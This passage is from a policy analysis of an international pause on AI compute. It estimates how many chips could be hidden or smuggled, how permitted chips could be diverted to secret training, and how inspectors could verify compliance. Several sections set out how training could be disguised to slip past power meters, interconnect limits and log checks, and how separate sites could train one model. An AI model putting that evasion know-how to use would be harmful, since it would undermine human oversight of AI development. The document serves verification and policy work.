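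A soft pause is somewhere between Plan A and a halt. If a competent project could hide 0.5 percent of pre-pause chips, it would have 5 percent as many chips as the lawful stock after a 90 percent cut, and 50 percent as many after a 99 percent cut. Of the 31 million chips in the mid-2026 stock, it would hide about 155,000, enough to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training in about six months or do a run nearly four times as large in two years. The 0.5 percent figure comes from a deal with joint inspections, so a hasty cut without them might miss more.

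Buterin's proposed pause would last one or two years, so a hidden project would not have a decade to improve its algorithms, as it does in the author's story. The project would still be dangerous if lawful training had stopped, because it would then build the next model. If lawful owners could keep training on the remaining 3.1 million chips, they would have twenty times as much compute as the hidden project and would probably stay ahead. But they would also keep advancing the frontier, which the pause was meant to prevent.

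## The case that permitted chips are the bigger loophole

If governments cut the world's AI compute by 90 percent, 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents would still be permitted to run. By the AI Futures Project's median estimate, these would outnumber hidden chips by about twenty to one. A violator might therefore find it easier to misuse permitted chips than to hide others.

Using permitted chips for a forbidden purpose is a form of diversion. The argument assumes a pause in which governments license some chips, mostly to run existing models for users, and forbid training on those chips. It applies less well to Buterin's scheme, because nobody would license or inspect the chips that his switch fails to reach.

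*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report led from the American research institute RAND, treats the misuse of known data centres and the search for hidden ones as separate problems. Koopmanschap and Barten do the same. They also compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on misuse at monitored sites than on hidden chips.

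### Misusing chips compared with hiding them

After a 90 percent cut, permitted chips offer a cheater far more compute than hidden ones. The AI Futures Project's range for a hidden project is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's stock, so the permitted 10 percent would be between 7 and 100 times as large. Growth in the stock does not change these ratios. After a 99 percent cut, however, a hidden project at the top of the range would have more chips than all the lawful owners together.

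No single cheater could use all the lawful chips, though. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that attribute about 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to China. If a 90 percent cut fell equally on every country, Chinese owners would keep about 112,000. The Chinese government would have to take nearly all of them to get 100,000 for secret training. American companies hold most of the world's chips, so an American cheater would need only a small share of the country's lawful chips. China would therefore have more reason than the United States to hide chips or use chips in other countries.

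Misusing permitted chips is also cheaper than buying and hiding others. At Rahman's figure of about $50,000 per H100, 100,000 hidden chips would cost $5 billion, and the project would also need a building, cooling and about 100 megawatts of electricity. A licensed data centre already has all of these, along with engineers who know the equipment and, unless inspectors have removed them, fast connections between the chips. The operator's main cost is lost revenue, which would be high because a pause would make lawful compute scarce and expensive.

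A hidden site avoids inspection until somebody finds it, whereas inspectors can visit a licensed site, count its chips and attach meters. But a single site with 100,000 H100s would draw about ten times the power above which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable. Staff could expose cheating on either route. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation, but that their value depends on how many accomplices a cheat has and how loyal they are. A hidden project can choose its staff for loyalty, whereas people at a licensed data centre took an ordinary job there, so misuse of a licensed site seems more exposed to a leak.

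A cheat at a licensed site would have better excuses than one at a hidden site. The chips are there lawfully, so inspectors would have to prove what they were doing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a monitoring design for rival governments, explains why that is hard. A record that fails a check may mean cheating, but the mismatch could also come from a cosmic ray flipping one bit in memory or a fault in the checking software. Cheats have less to fear if inspectors dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but if they treat every fault as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. The draft proposes a procedure, agreed in advance, that requires more and more disclosure until investigators can attribute the mismatch to error or malice.

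A government caught with a secret cluster has fewer excuses than one caught misusing permitted chips, because hiding the cluster is itself the violation. It could blame the secret cluster on a company or an accounting error, but that is hard to believe of 100,000 chips in one building.

### The share that equals 100,000 hidden chips

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in just under ten months. A cheat using permitted chips without disguising the run would have to divert 100,000 of them to do the same. That is 5 percent of the 2 million chips that would remain after a 90 percent cut at the end of 2025, but half of the 200,000 that would remain after a 99 percent cut.

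Disguising the training would increase the number of permitted chips a cheat has to divert. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a power meter outside the operator's control could reveal training that the operator had declared as inference. Only one of the eight disguises they simulated worked against their method, and in small experiments a model trained with it needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to learn as much. If the same penalty applied at frontier scale, which nobody has tested, a cheat would have to divert 193,000 to 367,000 permitted chips to match 100,000 hidden ones.

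| Cut and stock | Permitted chips (H100e) | Share to divert, no disguise | Share to divert, with disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, end of 2025 | 2 million | 5% | 10–18% |
| 90%, mid-2026 | 3.1 million | 3% | 6–12% |
| 99%, end of 2025 | 200,000 | 50% | 97–184% |
| 99%, mid-2026 | 310,000 | 32% | 62–118% |

Permitted chips are a serious loophole after a 90 percent cut but a small one after a 99 percent cut. After a 90 percent cut, a cheater would need a few percent of permitted capacity, or less than a fifth if it also disguised the training. After a 99 percent cut, it would need a third to a half of all permitted chips, and disguising the training could require more chips than exist. Users everywhere would notice losing that much service.

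### Renting chips abroad

Chinese technology companies have already shown that lawful access can replace smuggling. American export controls restrict which AI chips companies may sell to China, but Chinese companies may lawfully rent the same chips over the internet, even from data centres inside the United States (Tan 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). In December 2025, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the deal covers the equivalent of roughly 35,000 H100s. These chips could repeat GPT-5's final training run in about two months, but GPT-6 Astra's would take more than two years.

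Tencent is not the only Chinese company doing this. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tan, and INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used about 2,300 chips of the B200's generation in Indonesia. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. These deals vary a lot in importance. INF Tech's cluster, for example, is large enough to adapt a frontier model but far too small to train one.

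These deals show that a developer short of chips can get a large cluster by signing a contract. They are all legal, so they don't show that anyone would use a rented data centre to break a pause. Smuggling continues, but renting is a much simpler way to get access to chips. Renting would also complicate the start of a pause. Tan writes that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so governments would have to decide what happens to chips already promised to foreign tenants.

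A cheat who rents chips risks being detected by their owner. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, partly for privacy, but they have the technical means to do so. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres outside the United States because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily there than abroad. A cheat would have the same worry, so chips controlled by a friendly government would be safer.

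The Remote Access Security Act would extend American export controls to chip rental by treating remote use of a chip as an export. Officials could then require providers to check who their customers are. An earlier version stalled in the Senate, and by May 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a revised one. Tan reports objections that China would retaliate, that customers in other countries might turn to Chinese chips, and that American agencies could lose useful information about Chinese AI development. Customer checks would face the same objections during a pause, but they would also be more necessary, because restricting who owns chips does little if anyone can rent them.

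### How inspectors could tell running a model from training one

Running a model (inference) and training one use the same arithmetic, so inspectors cannot tell them apart by looking at single operations. The clearest difference is how much the machines have to communicate. In large training runs, many copies of the model process different data and must then combine what they have learned, usually every few seconds. In inference, each copy answers its own users and doesn't need to exchange anything with the others.

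*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a project supervised at MIRI, estimates how much more traffic a group of chips needs for training than for serving users, using DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At each training step, a group holding one copy of the model would send about 1.3 trillion bytes and receive the same amount. With a step every ten seconds, that is roughly 10^11 bytes per second each way. A group of 72 chips serving users would receive and produce only text, at about 10^6 bytes per second, so training needs around 100,000 times as much traffic.

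Inspectors could use this gap by limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, describes groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside. The chips could still answer users' requests, but the groups could not efficiently train a model together. Cameras and physical inspections could confirm that nobody had changed the cables, so the owner would not have to reveal any code.

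Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on a small scale, with two machines containing two A100 chips each. Training produced about a billion bytes per second of traffic between the machines and inference about 10,000, which matches the estimated ratio. They proposed a limit of a million bytes per second. At that speed, sending one set of updates for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take about fifteen days. Generating text, images and video stayed below the limit, although images came close, at 700,000 bytes per second. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded it, so a working system would need to exempt loading. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the approach promising, but see major downsides and warn that their test was not very realistic. Better training methods could also reduce the traffic that training needs.

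Inspectors could also check what the chips did if the data centre kept a detailed log of its work. They would choose entries at random and rerun them on other computers to see whether the output matched. Both sides would have to trust those computers not to leak anything, because the log contains trade secrets and users' messages.

Operators could once blame small differences between the original output and the repeat on the way AI chips round numbers and do not always add them in the same order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes that operators report extra information about how the chips did the calculation, so that inspectors can reproduce the output exactly. The paper concludes that a check then becomes pass or fail.

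Inspectors need to repeat only a small sample. Suppose a cheat diverts 5 percent of the permitted chips and hides this with false entries, so that one entry in twenty is false. If the inspectors choose 90 entries at random, they have a 99 percent chance of including at least one false entry (1 − 0.95^90). If half of the entries were false, seven would be enough. The system overview argues that sampling works well against a government that must keep its cheating secret, because one failure exposes it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the harm from exposure exceeds the expected gain.

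A sample of true entries does not prove that the log is complete. Recorders on the network cables could help. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes recorders that capture all the data entering and leaving a data centre and store a short code, or fingerprint, for each piece. The operator must later show that the declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. The paper does not cover hidden data centres, so this check would not help with the other route.

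Power meters provide a further check, since chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and communicating, which makes their power use rise and fall about once a second. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter on the building's supply that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes. It detected at least 87 percent of the best-disguised runs within a day, with false alarms for one lawful run in a thousand. They have not yet tested the method in a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm.

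Power readings are worse at showing how much work the chips did. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured A100 chips and found that the energy used per operation varies a good deal, so very different amounts of work can produce the same power reading. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out undeclared work equal to the machine's full capacity. Re-running the declared work and adding the strictest other restrictions cut the unexplained share to about 6 percent.

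Six percent of 2 million permitted chips is 120,000, slightly more than the hidden cluster in the example. A cheat could not easily use all of this capacity, because it would be spread thinly across every machine at every licensed site, and the method overstates the hidden work if anything. But the result suggests that adding up compute cannot by itself rule out a dangerous amount of misuse after a 90 percent cut. After a 99 percent cut, 6 percent would be 12,000 chips.

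Regular inspections support all these methods. Inspectors can match each chip's identifying number against a register, watch the entrances for chips being taken out, and confirm that meters and cables are where they should be. The working draft's target is to keep monitoring costs below 10 percent of hardware costs, and ideally below 1 percent. At $50,000 per H100, 2 million permitted chips cost about $100 billion, so 1 percent would be $1 billion.

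### How soon the checks could be ready, and how long they would hold

A United Nations brief by science advisers, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), lists how compute is split between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They expect that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks, but that cheats could probably get past the device-based ones until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start sooner.

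Scher and Thiergart give the most detailed build times. They assume strong political support and a well-funded government as the opponent.

| Check | Estimated time to build |
|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | under 1 year |
| Log of what each chip did | under 1 year |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | under 1 year |
| Comparing power and network readings with those of approved work | under 2 years |
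| Re-running a sample of declared work | 1–5 years |
| Secure monitoring hardware attached to chips | 2–5 years |
| Unplugging a data centre | under 1 year |

Engineers have since begun to build some of these. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) that it is developing a pilot system that records and re-runs work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures.

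*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal essay for specialists, considers how long such checks would last. Its author thinks the existing prototypes would probably be ineffective. Stricter versions might take about a year to build and would probably hold for at least another year, giving governments two years to develop sturdier security inside the chips themselves. The author later became more optimistic and expected engineers to build prototypes of some stricter checks within months.

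These estimates just about cover a two-year soft pause. If work on the stricter checks began on the first day, inspectors would have to rely on chip counts, connection limits and shutdowns for the first year, and the stricter checks would have to hold for the second. A government that started a year earlier would have far more margin. But the essay gives no assurance if the pause begins when AI systems are already doing research quickly, because those systems could invent training methods that the checks were not designed for. The unusually fast progress that Cotra and colleagues measured in 2026 makes this possibility more worrying.

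### The reply that known chips can be switched off

The strongest answer to all this is that inspectors already know where permitted chips are. If monitoring leaves doubt, the authorities can have the operator cut power to the whole site from one point, which is Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort. According to Scher and Thiergart, outsiders can confirm the shutdown from the electricity supply, and perhaps from thermal images, as long as they know what backup generators the site has. The authorities would have to find hidden chips before they could do any of this.

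The difference would grow during a long pause, since Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. They are confident in licensed sites, but less so where older chips lack built-in security. Devices outside the chip might be able to check those, but it is not yet known whether they would work in every case.

Switching chips off helps only if inspectors notice the misuse before the training run ends, because the finished model can be copied. They seem likely to notice in the 100,000-chip example, where the run would take almost ten months and monthly inspections would give them at least nine chances. Deciding to act would be harder, because lawful chips would be running services that people depend on, and shutting down a data centre could also stop other computing in the same building. If a reading were ambiguous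 and the operator had a plausible excuse, officials might well wait for more evidence.

Inspectors also need the host government's cooperation to cut the power. A government that expelled them could openly use every permitted chip on its territory. Baker and colleagues note that other countries could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, so they would know immediately, unlike with a hidden cluster. But they might not have long to respond. A country with 500,000 permitted chips could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in about two months. After a 99 percent cut in chips at the end of 2025, even a government that seized all 200,000 permitted chips in the world would need nearly five months.

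## How many chips could be hidden when a pause begins

Inspectors could begin a pause with a good count of the world's AI chips, but locating every chip would be much harder, and no government has ever tried. The closest evidence comes from US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and which smugglers have evaded on a large scale. This suggests that 0.5 to 5 percent of the world's AI chips could remain hidden when a pause begins. But smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden, and a government could hide chips in ways that smugglers can't.

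### Two ways of counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would then make up about a third of China's AI compute, or most of it at the top of the interval.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The diversion estimate covers chips that leave lawful supply outside China, and the resale estimate covers chips on sale inside China. The two should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful channel and then reach a buyer.

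To estimate diversion, Epoch AI added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed, and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raised the total by much more because most smuggling probably escapes notice. Its median assumption is that investigators and reporters detect 25 percent of the chips smugglers divert, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote puts the upper end at 60).

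The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the largest case and between none and all of the second largest. Taking the midpoint of each leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's 80 percent allowance for the accuracy of reports reduces that to about 150,000. If those 150,000 are a quarter of the true total, smugglers moved about 600,000; if they are a tenth, 1.5 million; and if they are 80 percent, 190,000. Epoch AI's own simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone could produce nearly all of the spread.

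Epoch AI based its detection rate for chip smuggling on rates for other crimes. Studies suggest that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and about 33 percent of corporate fraud. Epoch AI thinks chip smuggling resembles these crimes more than it resembles drug smuggling, because it leaves financial records and because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. The comparison is sensible, but nobody has been able to check it against actual chip smuggling. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence does not show whether the true rate is closer to 10 percent or 80 percent.

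The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors online in July 2024 and contacted 25 of them. A month later, the *New York Times* reported nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Including chips that companies import themselves raises the estimate to roughly 145,000.

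Sales rose in 2025, when the US government blocked exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips between April and July, and that one seller alone handled almost $400 million. The resale estimate for the whole period through the end of 2025 is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

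The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Both rely heavily on the same newspaper investigations and include several of the same deals. Epoch AI combines them by averaging simulated outcomes, which produces a narrower interval than either estimate has alone. That narrowing would be fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, so the interval should probably be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

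### Earlier estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had published a lower estimate for 2024 alone. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated a median of around 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modelled two routes: many small sellers each importing a modest number of chips, and cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buying large numbers directly and passing some on to China. They were almost sure that smugglers used small sellers in 2024, but gave only a 20 percent chance that smugglers also used cloud companies on a large scale. The largest cases to surface since then involve companies buying in bulk.

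Grunewald and Fist stress that they are extrapolating from known cases and that they focused on how large-scale smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail, so their figures probably understate the difficulties. But their earlier forecast was far too low by their own later estimate. In October 2023, they gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their later median for that year was eleven times as high.

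Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figure through 2025 and got a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compared all three estimates, converting the CNAS chip count into H100-equivalents.

| Period | CNAS and ChinaTalk (H100e) | Epoch AI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
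| Total | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The gap is smaller in numbers of chips, at 378,000 against 466,000. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the newer and faster models, so its average chip provides more compute. The overlap between the intervals is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI based its resale model on the CNAS method. If the CNAS assumptions about sellers are wrong, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

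Grunewald and Fist provide a check that does not depend on newspaper reports. They searched three Chinese websites for banned chips and found 132 listings. Among the listings that gave the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for individual cards about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Some of the listings may have been fake, and the largest deals would not appear on a public website, so the result mainly confirms that a sizeable market existed.

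### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases make up about 90 percent of the compute on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The other ten total about 28,000 H100-equivalents. Neither of the two large cases has reached a verdict that would establish how many chips ended up in China.

In the larger case, American prosecutors allege that people connected to Supermicro, a server manufacturer in California, diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through a company in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI estimates that these servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. Prosecutors specified only $510 million worth as having reached China, in April and May 2025, but they also allege that most of the servers went there and that the buyer could not have stored or used what it ordered. Epoch AI therefore assumes that at least half of the servers reached China.

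Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a fixer, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Supermicro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Taiwan has also indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports. They reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees (Slashdot, 2026, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*). Sun's plea makes it much harder to doubt that the scheme existed, but it does not show how many chips reached China.

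The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are mostly newer chips and amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. They may not be in China, so Epoch AI's simulation allows the number there to be anywhere from zero to 50,000.

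Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department blacklisted the company, barring it from buying advanced AI chips without a licence. Officials cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which does not prove that it happened (ChinaTechNews, *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether the company's local subsidiary re-exported chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026).

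The missing chips may still be found. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the firm found all 50,000 missing chips, the simplified calculation above would give about 430,000 smuggled H100-equivalents instead of 600,000.

The Megaspeed case also shows how long it can take to account for chips after someone notices a gap. The American investigation began in 2024. In June 2025, officials visited the company in Singapore, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. Seventeen months later, the whereabouts of the missing chips were still in dispute. By then, a one-year pause would have ended and a two-year pause would have been mostly over.

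Diplomatic concerns may have added to the delay. ChinaTechNews reported that the US Treasury Secretary publicly blamed the Commerce Secretary for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner, while President Trump said the Commerce Secretary was being careful not to upset China. Officials enforcing a pause would also be tempted to avoid a confrontation, and their evidence might be no clearer than the evidence against Megaspeed.

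### Chips without a known owner

Apart from smuggling, inspectors might also miss chips because the available data don't identify every owner. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's ownership data to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips sold by the end of 2025 to a named major owner. (They write "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, the data attribute 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

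Most of those 3.36 million are probably in the data centres of ordinary companies too small for Epoch AI to list separately. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research would trace many of them and leave around a million unaccounted for, though this is a rough judgement rather than a count. A million is about 5 percent of the world's stock.

Adding this million to the 660,000 smuggled chips would probably count many chips twice. The ownership data attribute 1.12 million chips to China, which is close to what Epoch AI thinks the country bought legally or made itself, so most of the smuggled chips must be counted elsewhere. Because the data start from total sales, the smuggled chips are most likely among the 3.36 million with other owners. If so, they could make up about two-thirds of the million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unexplained.

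Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound holds only if the known owners hide no chips. A government could take chips from a company in the ownership data, and the records would still list that company as the buyer. The ownership data also doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch AI's separate search of satellite images, permits and company documents had located sites holding only 15 percent of the chips, though it deliberately looked for large sites.

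### Why most smuggled chips are not hidden from a pause

People who smuggle chips into China are hiding them from the US government, not the Chinese government. Selling the chips is legal inside China, and some sellers advertise on Taobao and JD.com, two of the country's largest shopping sites. If the Chinese government joined a pause and ordered every owner to register their chips, it could start by questioning these sellers.

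Many of the buyers also seem to be ordinary businesses. Grunewald and Fist describe a deal in which a company in eastern China bought about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. Epoch AI identifies the buyer as an electrical appliance maker. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Businesses like these bought chips to use them, so they would have little reason to risk punishment by hiding a few hundred during a pause. They might still stay silent if they expected the United States to demand the chips back, so an amnesty would probably bring many of them forward.

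The 25 percent detection rate also reflects a very small enforcement effort. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, spent about $55 million on enforcement in 2024. According to Grunewald and Fist, it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limited its investigations inside China. They calculate that profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than twice the bureau's enforcement budget. Governments worried enough to shut down 90 percent of the world's AI compute would presumably spend far more.

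Inspectors could also use software developed by Nvidia that can report which country some of its newer chips are in (Tang and Tran 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). Early versions of such software locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles, which is too imprecise to lead inspectors to a building, but inspectors could concentrate on chips that appeared in the wrong country or stopped reporting. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 belong to this newer generation. Older chips, including most of those smuggled in 2024, would have to be located another way.

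The US government is also making new smuggling harder. In November 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Congress may pass several more export-control bills by the end of the year. These measures don't remove chips already in China, but if smuggling had stopped completely at the end of 2025, the smuggled share of the world's stock would have fallen from 3.3 to 2.1 percent by mid-2026.

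All of this assumes the Chinese government wants to find the chips. If it wanted to cheat, it could easily get hardware from the same sellers and buyers.

### What a government could hide

A government could hide chips without smuggling them. China had lawfully bought or made itself 1.12 million H100-equivalents. Hiding a tenth of them would conceal 112,000, or 0.55 percent of the world's stock, close to the AI Futures Project's median of 0.5 percent for a competent covert project. Hiding a quarter would conceal 1.4 percent, the top of the AI Futures Project's range.

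China can also buy more chips. In January 2026, the United States reopened sales of Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and more memory. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the new policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Actual purchases may be much lower, since Beijing has been approving imports selectively to protect its own chipmakers.

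The licences require exporters to identify who will use the chips and to restrict resale. Tang and Tran doubt that American officials can check compliance once the chips are in China, where owners can redirect them and shell companies can obscure who benefits. Smugglers depend on foreign suppliers and on everyone in the chain keeping quiet, but a government can control customs records and the electricity company, keep foreign inspectors out, and punish employees who talk. It can also start preparing long before it signs an agreement.

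Lawfully sold chips are easier to trace than smuggled ones because the manufacturer knows how many it sold and to whom. The gap at Megaspeed came to light because Nvidia could compare its sales with the chips at the company's sites. Inspectors could make a similar comparison for a million H200s sold lawfully to named Chinese companies. Chips from Chinese factories would be harder to check, because foreign inspectors would have to rely on Chinese production records or estimate output from the materials and machines the factories used.

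The evidence on smuggling has little bearing on what other governments could hide. An American project could draw on a far larger stock of legally owned chips, and there is no black market from which to estimate how well it could hide them. Countries with weaker access to chips seem able to hide much less. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent nearly 9,000 AI chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If these were H100s, repeating GPT-6 Astra's training run on them would take almost nine years.

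### A range for the hidden share

The total hidden at the start of a pause would be the chips a government had diverted plus the smuggled chips that nobody had declared or found. The table uses the end-2025 stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. A 90 percent cut would leave 2 million.

| Assumption | Hidden chips (H100e) | Share of world stock | Compared with the 2 million left |
|---|---|---|---|
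| One competent government project, nearly all smuggled chips found | 100,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| The same project, half of the smuggled chips found | 430,000 | about 2% | about 20% |
| A project at the top of the range, no smuggled chips found | 940,000 | about 5% | about 50% |

A range of 0.5 to 5 percent therefore seems reasonable, with about 2 percent as a best guess. The best guess assumes that half of the smuggled chips would be declared, and there is no direct evidence for that. The high case nearly matches the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for, but this is partly coincidence, because their figure excludes lawful chips that a government diverted.

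The true figure could fall outside this range. If smugglers moved 1.6 million chips, the top of Epoch AI's interval, and inspectors found none of them, the hidden share would be 8 percent even if no government diverted any chips. At the low end, a MIRI researcher who works on the institute's draft treaty guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, or 0.05 to 2.5 percent of the end-2025 stock. The researcher is assuming intrusive inspections and governments that take the danger very seriously.

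After a 99 percent cut, the same hidden chips would have between half and nearly five times the compute of all the permitted chips combined.

Even the low case exceeds the 80,000 H100s that could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in a year. In the low case, a single government would already control nearly all the hidden chips. In the middle case, about three-quarters would be smuggled chips, spread among many buyers, most of whom had ordered a few hundred or a few thousand each. Anyone who wanted to train a large model on the smuggled chips would first have to gather them in one place or find a way to train across the sites where they already were.

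## Whether scattered or smuggled chips can train a frontier model

Smuggled chips are less useful for training than the same number of chips in one data centre, because they are spread across many buildings, belong to several generations, and can't go back to the manufacturer for repair. For a run as large as GPT-6 Astra's, the biggest problem is that they are spread out. Several sites can now train one model over ordinary internet connections, but each added site makes the chips less productive, and nobody has tried this at anywhere near frontier scale.

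### Why training needs fast connections

One chip would take thousands of years to do a large training run, so developers split each batch of data among groups of chips, with each group holding a copy of the model. After every step, the groups have to combine their changes to the weights, or the copies would drift apart. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and its training took about 235,000 such steps.

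Links in a modern data centre carry 400 billion bits per second or more, whereas a typical home connection uploads about 60 million. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, one exchange of training updates over the home connection would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years. The model could have only about 600 million weights if each exchange had to finish within ten minutes.

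Even in one building, chips may not reach the 40 percent of rated speed assumed so far. In August 2026, the open research project Marin began training a model with 535 billion weights on 11 racks of 72 Nvidia chips, as Huxiu reported in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Marin planned to use about 2.7×10^24 FLOP over about three months. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports that the chips have reached 21.5 percent of their rated speed, about half the assumed figure. A hidden project that did no better would need about 150,000 H100s, not 80,000, to repeat GPT-6 Astra's run in a year.

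Marin is a small team, so a frontier lab's engineers would probably get more out of the same hardware. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the team had grown from one full-time employee to ten in a year. Hall also described the run's first weeks as almost boringly smooth. So a few hundred good chips in one place and a few skilled people are enough to train a large model, though not a frontier one.

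### How separate sites can train one model

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that needs far less communication. Most work on training over slow links now builds on it. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own portion of the data. It trains alone for a fixed number of steps and then compares its weights with the ones it started from. The sites send in these differences, a coordinator averages them and applies the average to the shared copy, and all the sites start the next round from the result:

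new shared weights = old shared weights + step size × average change across sites

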